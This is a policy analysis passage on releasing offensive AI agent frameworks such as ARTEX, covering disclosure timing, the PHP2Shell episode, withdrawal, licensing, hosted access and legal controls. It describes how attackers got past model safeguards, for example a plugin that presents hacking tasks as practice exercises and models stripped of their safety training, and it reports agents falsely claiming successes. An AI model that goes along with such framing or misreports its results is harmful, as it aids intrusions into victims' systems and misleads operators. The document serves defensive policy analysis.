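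*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) argues that publishing software flaws often helps defenders for reasons particular to software. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Attackers might also have found the flaw without help.

These conditions are missing in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A uranium centrifuge design does not help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons. AI is often used to imitate people, so the weakness it exploits may be a habit that no software update can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude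 that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their argument is about research that imitates human activity, whereas ARTEX mostly attacks computers. Their conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to orchestration software, but the factors behind it still apply.

### Who gains from a published framework

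The first factor is whether attackers would get the same thing without the publication. The intrusions run with ordinary coding agents suggest that many could. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that researchers should consider all potential attackers, not only the most capable. They also say researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

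Attackers also have to be able to use what they get. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. The operator behind BOSSAI may have been in this zone. He ran several free platforms but pasted one agent's reports into another by hand, which suggests he could not write his own orchestration software.

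Coding agents change who gains from a published framework. More people can now build their own, so they gain less from a published one. But beginners can also ask a coding agent to install and configure a framework that would once have been too difficult for them. Nobody has measured which group is larger.

Defenders learn something new from a published flaw, whereas a framework that tries default passwords and old flaws mainly shows them which of their machines have familiar weaknesses.

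Defensive tools can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, partly to help people learn to detect them. When they discarded the articles their own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector had many new examples to learn from. An intruder with a published set of detection rules could filter an agent's commands in the same way.

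### A flaw with a fix and a framework without one

The remaining factors are whether a fix exists, who has to apply it and how quickly they can. Publishing a flaw in an agent framework differs greatly on these factors from publishing a framework that attacks other systems.

| | Publishing a flaw in an agent framework | Publishing a framework that exploits many flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write the fix | The framework's maintainers | The makers and owners of every system it can attack |
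| What the fix is | A change to particular lines of code | New passwords, old patches, closed services and much else |
| Who has to apply it | Users of the framework and maintainers of forks | Every potential victim |
| How fast | Days or weeks, if users update | Years for some systems, and never for others |

Suppose a researcher finds that LangGraph sometimes skips an approval gate. LangChain, which maintains LangGraph, can fix the code and tell users to update. The researcher can set a deadline for the fix, and customers can complain if the company misses it. Active forks don't receive the fix automatically, but publishing the flaw can still lead to its repair.

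ARTEX also skips its approval step, but the argument that disclosure leads to a useful repair is weaker here. The developer had already withdrawn the code when reviewers published the problem, so there may be no maintainer to pressure into fixing it. A repair would also help the intruders who use ARTEX.

Releasing a framework like ARTEX doesn't pressure anyone in particular to fix a weakness. A hospital with a default password does not know that the release concerns it, and ARTEX's developer cannot fix the hospital's system.

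A small calculation shows why patching one flaw does little against such a framework. Suppose that it can exploit ten weaknesses, that each is present in 5% of organisations, and that they occur independently. The chance that an organisation has at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If every organisation repairs one of the ten weaknesses, an attacker's chance of getting in with the framework falls only from 40% to 37%. An attacker with code for only that weakness would go from a 5% chance to zero. The numbers are invented, and real weaknesses tend to occur together in badly run organisations. That overlap would lower the 40%, but an attacker could still use the framework to exploit the other nine weaknesses.

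Some fixes can still protect many potential victims at once. A manufacturer can stop shipping devices with a default password, and a company that hosts a model can refuse requests from a known attack framework. Shevlane and Dafoe see such central fixes as a reason in favour of publication. Intruders who run an open-weight model on their own machines would avoid the host's refusals, but not the manufacturer's change.

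Disclosure norms fit general oversight software much better. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe note that when nobody intends the harm, the key remedy is often to fix the technology itself. If a popular framework lets agents delete files without asking, its maintainers can change the default for everyone who updates. Open code helps outsiders find such problems, and maintainers have a reason to fix them because careful customers will otherwise leave.

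Shevlane and Dafoe also limit their analysis to security, leaving out the economic and scientific benefits of publication. A release that makes attacks somewhat easier could therefore still be worthwhile overall. This omission matters more for LangGraph than for ARTEX.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

AI is also changing how well disclosure works for ordinary flaws. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

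The maintainers had seen the first signs two years earlier, in 2024, when the security company Quarkslab audited PHP's core. A developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed a deeper problem in what PHP does when it runs out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

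Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* is an account by Mihail Kirov, who took part in the audit and now works for Tolmo, a security company. Quarkslab's public report had left two related findings blank until fixes were ready. This secrecy removed much of the outside pressure, because hosting companies had nothing to act on or ask about. Kirov had classified one of the two findings as a way to crash a server. When he returned to the old test in 2026, he found that it would have revealed the more serious problem if he had used a slightly different input and another common type of server.

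Publishing the findings in 2024 might have ended the deadlock, but it would also have drawn attackers to a problem affecting most of the web while the maintainers were still arguing about a fix. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the problem in the next two years, so secrecy may well have been the better choice at the time, though it was a mistake to let it continue without a deadline.

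Several teams then found the problem within weeks. The security company Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz followed on 24 August. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

The maintainers and finders kept the flaws secret for ten weeks. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Moussouris (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* that Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack half an hour later. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, published versions containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted because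 attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral breach of the agreement and said its team had found no working public exploit.

Both sides may have been right about the facts, because attackers can use an exploit without publishing it. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it had identified an attempt dating from 17 October, four days before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) adds that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. This fits the honeypot study, in which attackers learned from patches, but the delay had shrunk from an average of 16 days to almost nothing.

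The damage seems to have been much smaller than people feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account. Some break-ins were serious, however. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and had targets in four countries.

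In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was asking by December whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of known victims is not enough to tell, because many sites installed the fix quickly or went offline until they could. Estimating how much damage would have occurred without that response would require data on similar sites that did nothing.

Someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release, and the maintainers scheduled a fix for November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. The details were therefore public for about four weeks before the fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November updates also corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

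### Pressure on disclosure deadlines

Coordinated disclosure works best when few people know about the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's programme for coordinating disclosure with other companies, helped organise the response to a flaw in the internet's address system in 2008. A security company still accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. She argues that each additional finder adds a party to an agreement that cannot include everyone, and makes a leak more likely.

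If each of m parties has a chance p of leaking the secret in any week, the chance that it survives t weeks is

(1 − p)^(m·t)

If each party that knew about a flaw had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking it each week, the flaw would have a 61% chance of staying secret for ten weeks with five parties, 37% with ten, and 13% with twenty. Halving the time helps as much as halving the number of parties. This calculation assumes that the parties leak independently and that no outsider finds the flaw, and AI makes the second assumption less realistic.

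Lorenc said his team found the PHP flaws in one night with a leading AI model, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris concludes. Lorenc's team already had unusual expertise, so most people who heard the same hint would probably have found nothing.

This creates a problem for a recent change in disclosure practice. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix what it finds. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it also names the maker and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. The notice helps companies that build on the product prepare for a patch, but it contains about as much information as the hint Lorenc's team received.

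Chainguard's 2026 policy shortens the disclosure window only when there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Otherwise, the company keeps to coordinated disclosure. The exception is sensible in principle, since staying silent at that point protects the attackers. But it lets one party judge the evidence for everyone else, and releasing details early can show attackers what the flaw is before most users have a fix.

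AI gives reasons for both shorter and longer disclosure deadlines. Several teams may find the same flaw within days, so keeping it secret for long is less useful. But a shorter deadline would do little good if maintainers cannot meet it. They still need time to change 200 files without breaking other people's software, and they have more reports to read. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

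AI may also make the figures from Householder and colleagues outdated. If only 4% of flaws had public attack code because the code was hard to write, a capable agent could write it for many of the rest. The memory problem in PHP was harmless in practice for two years because nobody knew how to exploit it. Orchestration software could also let one person test many neglected flaws at once, and defenders could use it to do the same.

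### Published attack knowledge as training data

People can now also benefit from published attack knowledge without ever reading it. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* is an essay by Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's adversary simulation team. In the debate over Metasploit and similar tools, he had thought that the value of sharing usually outweighed the harm. He doubts that this balance will last, for the following reasons:

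1. Developers train models on text and code from the internet, including research on attacks.
2. The models turn this material into help that anyone can use.
3. Attackers once needed time and skill to apply a published technique, which gave defenders time to respond.
4. Models shorten that delay, so the same publication now does more harm.

Fussell expects researchers to move their newest work into private groups, give talks without releasing the code, and share tools only with people they know. Newcomers would then find it harder to learn, and companies that write detection rules from public research would need private partnerships.

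The first two steps are sound as a general description, and the intruder who breached 14 companies with vague instructions illustrates the third. But Fussell does not measure how much any publication improves a model. One more article about a familiar technique probably adds almost nothing to the thousands already online. An article about a new technique could add more, and keeping it out of training data would not be enough, because an agent with a browser can read it the day it appears.

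Withholding new techniques would also have done little to prevent most of this year's documented attacks, which relied on default passwords and known flaws. It would matter more for the best-protected organisations, whose attackers need new techniques. Fussell's team also sells simulated attacks, and he says one benefit of private sharing is that professionals' methods would work for longer. This would help authorised testers, but it would also leave defenders outside the private groups exposed to the same methods for longer.

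For orchestration software, the possibility that models will be trained on it is a secondary concern, because anyone can run a published framework immediately. Over time, though, models trained on its code and instructions might learn to plan an intrusion and divide up the work without the framework. Publishing it would then also help people who had never downloaded it, including defenders who ask a model to test their own systems.

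## Whether a released tool can be withdrawn or limited

Open release would be less risky if developers could take a tool back once people began to misuse it. A release is irreversible to the extent that people can still get and run the tool after its developer withdraws it. Deleting a project from GitHub removes the official copy and usually ends official updates. It does not affect copies on other people's machines, and the project's forks stay on GitHub.

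In autumn 2026, ARTEX's developer and CyberStrikeAI's owner withdrew their frameworks after reports of attacks, which provides some evidence of what a withdrawal achieves.

### ARTEX before and after 8 October

Greig dates ARTEX's first appearance to August, while Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, dates it to July. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) gives the most precise date, 26 July, which it attributes to Censys. That date is probably right. The FBI dates the first known attacks to August, which may explain Greig's date.

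On 7 October CrowdStrike reported the attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The developer of ARTEX, who publishes as Autumn-27, responded on GitHub the next day, denying any part in the attacks and describing ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and authorised tests. The developer also announced that the project would become closed source and receive no more updates. YAC News notes that GitHub shows the same error page for a deleted project and a hidden one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developer erased the code or kept it privately.

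ARTEX had been public for 74 days by then. Autumn-27 had released it under the AGPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and share the code. The developer cannot revoke that licence for people who keep to its terms, so they could go on sharing ARTEX without infringing copyright.

According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), an English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub on the day the original disappeared. By 24 November, the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks. Censys estimates that the original had collected at most 2,000 stars in its ten weeks online.

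YAC News lists other copies, including one that its maintainer describes as continuously updated. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 compiled copies and sorted them into 11 families of forks, some with new names and some with harmless-looking page titles. The FBI and Google both mention a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither names the seller.

In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed several people who were still distributing ARTEX in late November. He also asked them about requests to take it down, and the title of his newsletter, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026), seems to come from one of their answers. Each distributor can truthfully say that the code would still be available elsewhere if they removed their copy, just as each developer of ten similar frameworks can say that the other nine would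 remain. But a translation can also bring in people who would never have used the Chinese original.

YAC News reports that a copy of ARTEX on Docker Hub, a public registry of ready-to-run software packages, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the user's machine. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 installations visible on the internet were running it in early November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. If an intruder installed this copy, the backdoor's owner could take the data the intruder had stolen, which could harm the victims a second time.

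### Counting ARTEX consoles

Operators direct ARTEX's agents from a web page called a console. In early November, Censys found 1,465 machines that exposed a console to the internet. Poireault reports that about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves about 815 that looked like separate deployments. A few operators could be responsible for the 650. The true total could also be higher, because a console does not have to be public, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* points out.

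The security company Intezer counted consoles over a longer period, from 1 June to 24 November, and found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October. The Hacker News writes that the withdrawal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened".

ARTEX spread after the withdrawal, but the figures don't show whether the withdrawal slowed it. Growth had already begun. Of the 831 consoles that appeared before 8 October, only a few dozen can date from August, so roughly 140 a week must have appeared in September and early October. News of the attacks in South Korea and Japan then made ARTEX famous. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, the English translation gained a new fork about every two minutes. Without the withdrawal, the number of new consoles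 might have reached 2,000 a week, or it might have been the same.

Intezer also counted internet addresses rather than operators. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, and an operator who moved to a new address that often would be counted about six times between the withdrawal and 24 November. The number of consoles online in the last week, about 4,200, is a better measure of ARTEX's size, although it too includes researchers and authorised testers. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, reports slower growth. It says the number of internet-accessible agents such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI has almost doubled since October, but does not explain how it counted them.

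A fairer test would compare ARTEX with frameworks whose developers left them online. If Cairn and PentAGI, another open framework, grew tenfold after the publicity while ARTEX grew only fivefold, the withdrawal would probably have helped limit ARTEX's growth. Intezer counted several frameworks in the same way and found a much higher total for ARTEX. But its totals cover the whole period, so they don't show how much each framework grew after the publicity. They also undercount PentAGI and Cairn, which were already online when the data began.

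### CyberStrikeAI's withdrawal

ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued the open version on 26 November, a little over a year after its first release. The Hacker News reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, and that independent forks were still accessible afterwards. The reports appeared only days after the withdrawal, and nobody has yet published a count of installations before and after it.

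As a rough calculation, suppose GitHub tried to delete all 1,300 forks and had a 99% chance of catching each one. On average, 13 would survive, and the chance of catching them all would be about one in 470,000. GitHub could do better by deleting a whole family of forks together, but it has no control over copies on other sites or private machines.

ThreatBook now offers a closed edition to "verified enterprises only", so it had a commercial reason as well as a security reason to end the free version. Its warning that users should question the safety of forks also serves its commercial interest, though the backdoored copy of ARTEX suggests the warning is sound.

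### What a withdrawal can still achieve

The most plausible benefit of withdrawing a tool is that it discourages casual users, some of whom will not bother to find a fork and decide whether to trust it. But many of the people who give up may be lawful users. A company with a policy against software of unknown origin will probably stop using a withdrawn tool, while an intruder is less likely to be bound by one. No published figures separate the lawful users who give up from the people who would have misused the tool.

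Users also stop receiving the original developer's updates. But an agent framework still improves when its operator connects a better model, and volunteers have kept at least one version of ARTEX up to date.

Withdrawing a tool has even less effect when its operators already have alternatives. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the machines that ran ARTEX, and some machines ran other frameworks too.

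An earlier withdrawal would have had a better chance of working. In August few people were running ARTEX, and one attacker had already left files exposed on the internet. TechRadar reports that the files were exposed about seven weeks before CrowdStrike described the attacks. A researcher who found them at once could have warned Autumn-27 while there were few copies of the tool. The developer would then have had to decide whether one attacker was reason enough to withdraw a tool that honest testers were using.

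### Releasing only part of a tool

Withdrawing a tool does not remove existing copies, so the choices a developer makes before release matter more. A developer can publish the functions for logging, approving and pausing but withhold the instructions and connections that make agents attack. A company that supervises its own customer service agents loses nothing, but authorised testers have to buy or build the withheld parts. LangGraph is already close to this kind of release.

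But attackers can supply the missing parts themselves. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes attacks that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed. The attackers used DeepSeek Harness, an agent program, with a plugin called "Red Team Mode". The plugin's instructions present hacking tasks to the model as practice exercises, which gets around the model's safety rules. One agent handed out tasks and reviewed the results. Five others gathered information, mapped targets, found weaknesses, broke in and kept access.

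Leaving out the attack parts offers limited protection because many of them are written instructions and links to free testing tools, which others can easily reproduce. A partial release still keeps a finished product from people who cannot assemble one, and there seem to be many of them. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were looking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run these frameworks.

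### Safe defaults and identifiable traffic

A developer can ship a tool with approval prompts switched on, narrow permissions and a sandbox. These defaults slow users down a little and help careless operators most. They fail when the operator switches them off or when a product built on the tool ignores them. ARTEX, for example, skips an approval step that The Hacker News notes is part of its underlying engine.

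Operators leave many settings unchanged, but this is only limited evidence that they would keep safe defaults. About three-quarters of the exposed ARTEX consoles used the standard port, the numbered channel through which a browser reaches the page. However, Intezer found the consoles by ARTEX's browser-tab icon, so it counted only operators who had left the icon unchanged, and they were probably less inclined to change other settings too. Operators also have less reason to change a port, which takes none of their time, than to turn off an approval prompt that interrupts their work.

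The icon was useful because all the builds carried it, including the translation and renamed forks, which made the consoles easier to count. A developer could add similar marks on purpose, for example by having every agent include the framework's name in its requests. Defenders could then block the agents or look for them in old records. Such marks would make the tool less useful to authorised testers, who often want to know whether a company would notice an attacker trying to hide.

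Operators can defeat marks of this kind by editing the code, as intruders did when they disabled the identifiers in Cobalt Strike. ARTEX's agents are hard to block by their traffic even when the code is unedited. ReversingLabs found that the agents changed how they identified themselves with each burst of password guesses and replaced blocked addresses within minutes. A mark on the console survived in the forks, perhaps because few operators knew that anyone was using it to find them. Publishing the counts may have alerted more of them.

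### Licence conditions

A licence can forbid attacks on systems without their owners' permission. This alone adds little protection, because someone prepared to commit a computer crime is unlikely to worry about breaking a licence. CyberStrikeAI's project page carried a similar warning, and The Hacker News concludes that it did little to stop misuse.

A restrictive licence may be more useful against people who redistribute the software, since the owner can ask GitHub to remove copies that infringe copyright. But it also burdens lawful users, whose lawyers must work out what it forbids. The widely used Open Source Definition doesn't allow licences to restrict what a program is used for, so a project with such a restriction is not open source by that standard.

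A leak at Anthropic in spring 2026 shows how far copyright can help withdraw released code. A packaging error exposed the source code of the software around Claude Code, and people copied it to thousands of GitHub projects within hours, according to Trend Micro. Anthropic sent takedown notices. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that one notice named a project and nearly 100 forks, but GitHub also removed many lawful forks of Anthropic's public code before the mistake was reversed. Anthropic had never licensed the leaked code for copying and could pay lawyers to pursue the copies, but a lone developer who releases a tool under an open licence has neither advantage.

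The AGPL may still give Autumn-27 a little control over how others distribute the tool. It requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer the source code on the same terms. If a stranger is selling ARTEX PRO without offering the code, Autumn-27 could claim infringement. But if the claim succeeded, the seller would have to either publish the code or stop selling ARTEX PRO, and publishing the code would hardly reduce misuse.

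### Vetted, delayed and hosted access

Under vetted access, a developer gives a tool only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. ThreatBook's closed edition is an example. Small organisations and independent researchers may fail the checks or be unable to pay, and a customer can leak the software, as happened with Cobalt Strike.

Delayed access gives defenders the tool first and everyone else later. Take the earlier example of a flaw that a defender would find in 20 days and repair in another 30, while an attacker would find it in 60. A tool that makes searches four times as fast lets the defender finish on day 35. An attacker who gets the same tool L days late spends those days searching at the old speed, covers L/60 of the work, and does the rest four times as fast. The attacker finds the flaw on day

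L + 15(1 − L/60) = 15 + 0.75L

The defender finishes first if L is at least 27 days. If the repair took 60 days, the defender would need a head start of 67 days. The attacker would need less time than that even without the tool, so no delay would be enough. A delay therefore works best for flaws that defenders can repair quickly. It helps with the default passwords and old weaknesses that most of this year's attacks exploited only if defenders use the time to fix them.

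In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This gave defenders a head start of roughly two months. How much they gained from it is uncertain, because an outside review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

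Glasswing is an imperfect precedent for orchestration software. The model ran on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could end participants' access. A company that sends customers a copy of its code cannot end their access this way.

A developer can keep the power to withdraw or limit a tool by offering it only as a hosted service, so that the code stays on the developer's machines. The developer can then watch for misuse, close accounts and update the tool for everyone at once. It can also ask customers to prove that they control a target, for example by placing a code it has issued on the target's website. This check is stronger than the scope checks in a downloaded framework, where the operator types in the list of permitted targets.

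The check can fail if an intruder already controls the website or if one server holds several companies' sites. Customers also have to reveal their weaknesses to the host, and a break-in there could expose every customer's weaknesses at once. Outsiders can't inspect the code, which is how Café Security Research found the faults in ARTEX.

Criminals can offer hosted services too. Gray expects pay-per-use services that run an attack framework for the buyer, much as ransomware groups already rent out their software. Buyers would not have to install and run the framework themselves, a difficulty that may be holding back some beginners. A free framework makes such a service cheaper to start, so an open release could help attackers who never download the code.

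### Controls outside the software

Other companies can limit misuse even after a framework has spread, but how well depends largely on where the intruder runs the model.

| Who can act | If the intruder uses a hosted model | If the intruder runs an open-weight model on private machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can refuse requests and close accounts | Cannot see or stop the use |
| Owners of model accounts | Can make their access harder to steal | No effect |
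| Developer of the model's safeguards | Can update them | Can only hope that they survive tampering |
| Code host | Can remove copies | Can remove copies, with no effect after download |
| Cloud or internet provider | Can close rented servers and block traffic | Can still close servers and block traffic used in the attack |
| Potential victim | Can repair weaknesses and detect the attack | Can do the same |

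Model providers are best placed to see misuse because they receive every request sent to their models. Anthropic used this information to ban the accounts behind GTG-1002. But receiving the requests does not guarantee that a provider will act on them, and the intruder who breached 14 companies kept working with Claude and Codex after a few refusals. According to TechRadar, the South Korean attacker used DeepSeek as the main model and also ran Claude Code and Grok, so each provider saw only some of the attacker's requests.

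Money is not much of a barrier either. Poireault cites Check Point's finding that ARTEX's agents ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars, although the agents failed at times and reported successes that had not happened.

Intruders can avoid both the bill and the provider's checks by stealing someone else's access. Censys found software for sharing or reselling access to models on 43 of the 1,465 ARTEX machines. Companies also use such software lawfully, so finding it doesn't prove theft. Companies can protect themselves by replacing their keys often, capping what each key may spend and limiting which network addresses can use it. Providers can look for sudden changes in an account's activity. These measures make stolen access less useful, but they may also push intruders towards models they can run themselves.

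Developers of open-weight models mostly rely on training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, and the BOSSAI operator used models already stripped of their safety training. A developer can instead leave detailed attack material out of the original training data. Restoring that knowledge would be harder for an intruder than removing refusals. However, an agent can look up much of the material online, and a model that understands ordinary programming will still understand a good deal about attacks. Leaving the material out would also make the model somewhat less useful to defenders.

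### Code hosts and cloud companies

In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's attack code for flaws in Exchange, an email server made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft's product. In June, GitHub revised its rules on security software to explicitly allow dual-use tools and research into attack code. The revised rules banned direct support for unlawful attacks, such as using GitHub to deliver malware to victims. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub could also restrict dual-use material to interrupt an attack that relied on its site.

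These rules don't cover ARTEX, because an intruder downloads it once and then attacks from another machine, so GitHub is not part of the attack itself. The English translation was still on GitHub on 24 November 2026, 11 days after the FBI's alert, which suggests that GitHub still tolerated such frameworks or had not yet decided what to do.

GitHub treats code that harms the people who download it very differently. Sophos researchers found many projects there with hidden backdoors and reported those still active. By the time they published *The strange tale of ischhfd83*, the vast majority were gone. A hidden backdoor has no honest use, but removing ARTEX would also affect testers and the researchers who write rules to detect it. A broader ban would require GitHub to decide which security tools are too dangerous, and popular projects such as Metasploit would be difficult cases.

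GitHub could limit access to a framework known to be in criminal use without banning it. It could require a login to download the framework, or keep it out of search results and lists of popular projects. Determined intruders would still get a copy, but these limits might have slowed the growth of the English translation in November, because much of that growth probably came from curious people who had just read about ARTEX.

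Cloud companies can act later, when someone runs the tool. Their terms normally forbid attacks on others, and they can close an account after a complaint. A console alone is weak grounds for closing an account, because most cloud companies let customers test their own systems. If the 650 consoles in two blocks of hosting were being used for attacks, a provider might have a large effect by closing the accounts that run them.

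Slow removal is again a problem. Fortra and its partners took just under a week on average to remove a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike from an American server after detecting it, and half of the ARTEX consoles disappeared within about eight days anyway. Closing the account that rents the servers should therefore work better than blocking addresses one by one, although an intruder can open another account with false or stolen details.

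These companies still have some influence over an intruder who runs the model at home. The agents have to reach their victims through the internet, and most intruders avoid attacking from their own address, so they rent servers or break into other people's. Investigators can trace those servers and shut them down, but they cannot stop the intruder from using the model to plan the next attack. The most dependable protection is therefore the potential victims' own repairs and defences.

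### Export controls and computer misuse law

Export controls barely apply to free code. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states coordinate their export rules, added intrusion software to its lists in 2013. The term covers programs designed to evade a device's protections and take data or run an outsider's instructions. The controls apply mainly to software specially designed to create, deliver or command such programs. Parts of ARTEX might fit this description, but a general framework like LangGraph would not.

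The arrangement exempts software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. American rules exclude most published code. After researchers complained that the controls would hinder their work, the participating states added exemptions in 2017 for sharing information to disclose flaws or respond to attacks.

As a result, a company that sells an attack framework abroad to vetted customers may need an export licence, while a developer who releases the same framework publicly may not. The exemption protects research and would be hard to drop without burdening thousands of harmless projects. But it also gives developers a legal reason to prefer public release, which is the hardest kind to limit. China does not take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement and has its own export rules, so the arrangement would not have bound ARTEX's developer even without the exemption.

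Computer misuse law depends more on what the supplier intends or believes. In Britain it is an offence to supply a tool intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or believing that someone is likely to. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the developer made the tool solely for crime and whether many people use it lawfully. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, targets tools designed mainly for crime and excludes authorised testing. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court held that a tool's suitability for crime was not enough to bring it under the German offence.

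Under such laws, when someone shares a tool can matter. In July, Autumn-27 could plausibly have expected most users to be testers. Someone who distributes ARTEX after the FBI's alert knows that criminals are using it, and would find it harder to deny believing that more criminals will use it. A prosecutor would still have to address what share of users are criminals, and there are no good figures for this. Many distributors are also anonymous or live in countries that would not cooperate.

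It would be easier to prosecute the hosted criminal services that Gray expects. Their sellers would take payment for attacks and run servers that the police could seize, and they would be unlikely to convince a court that they expected their customers to be authorised testers.
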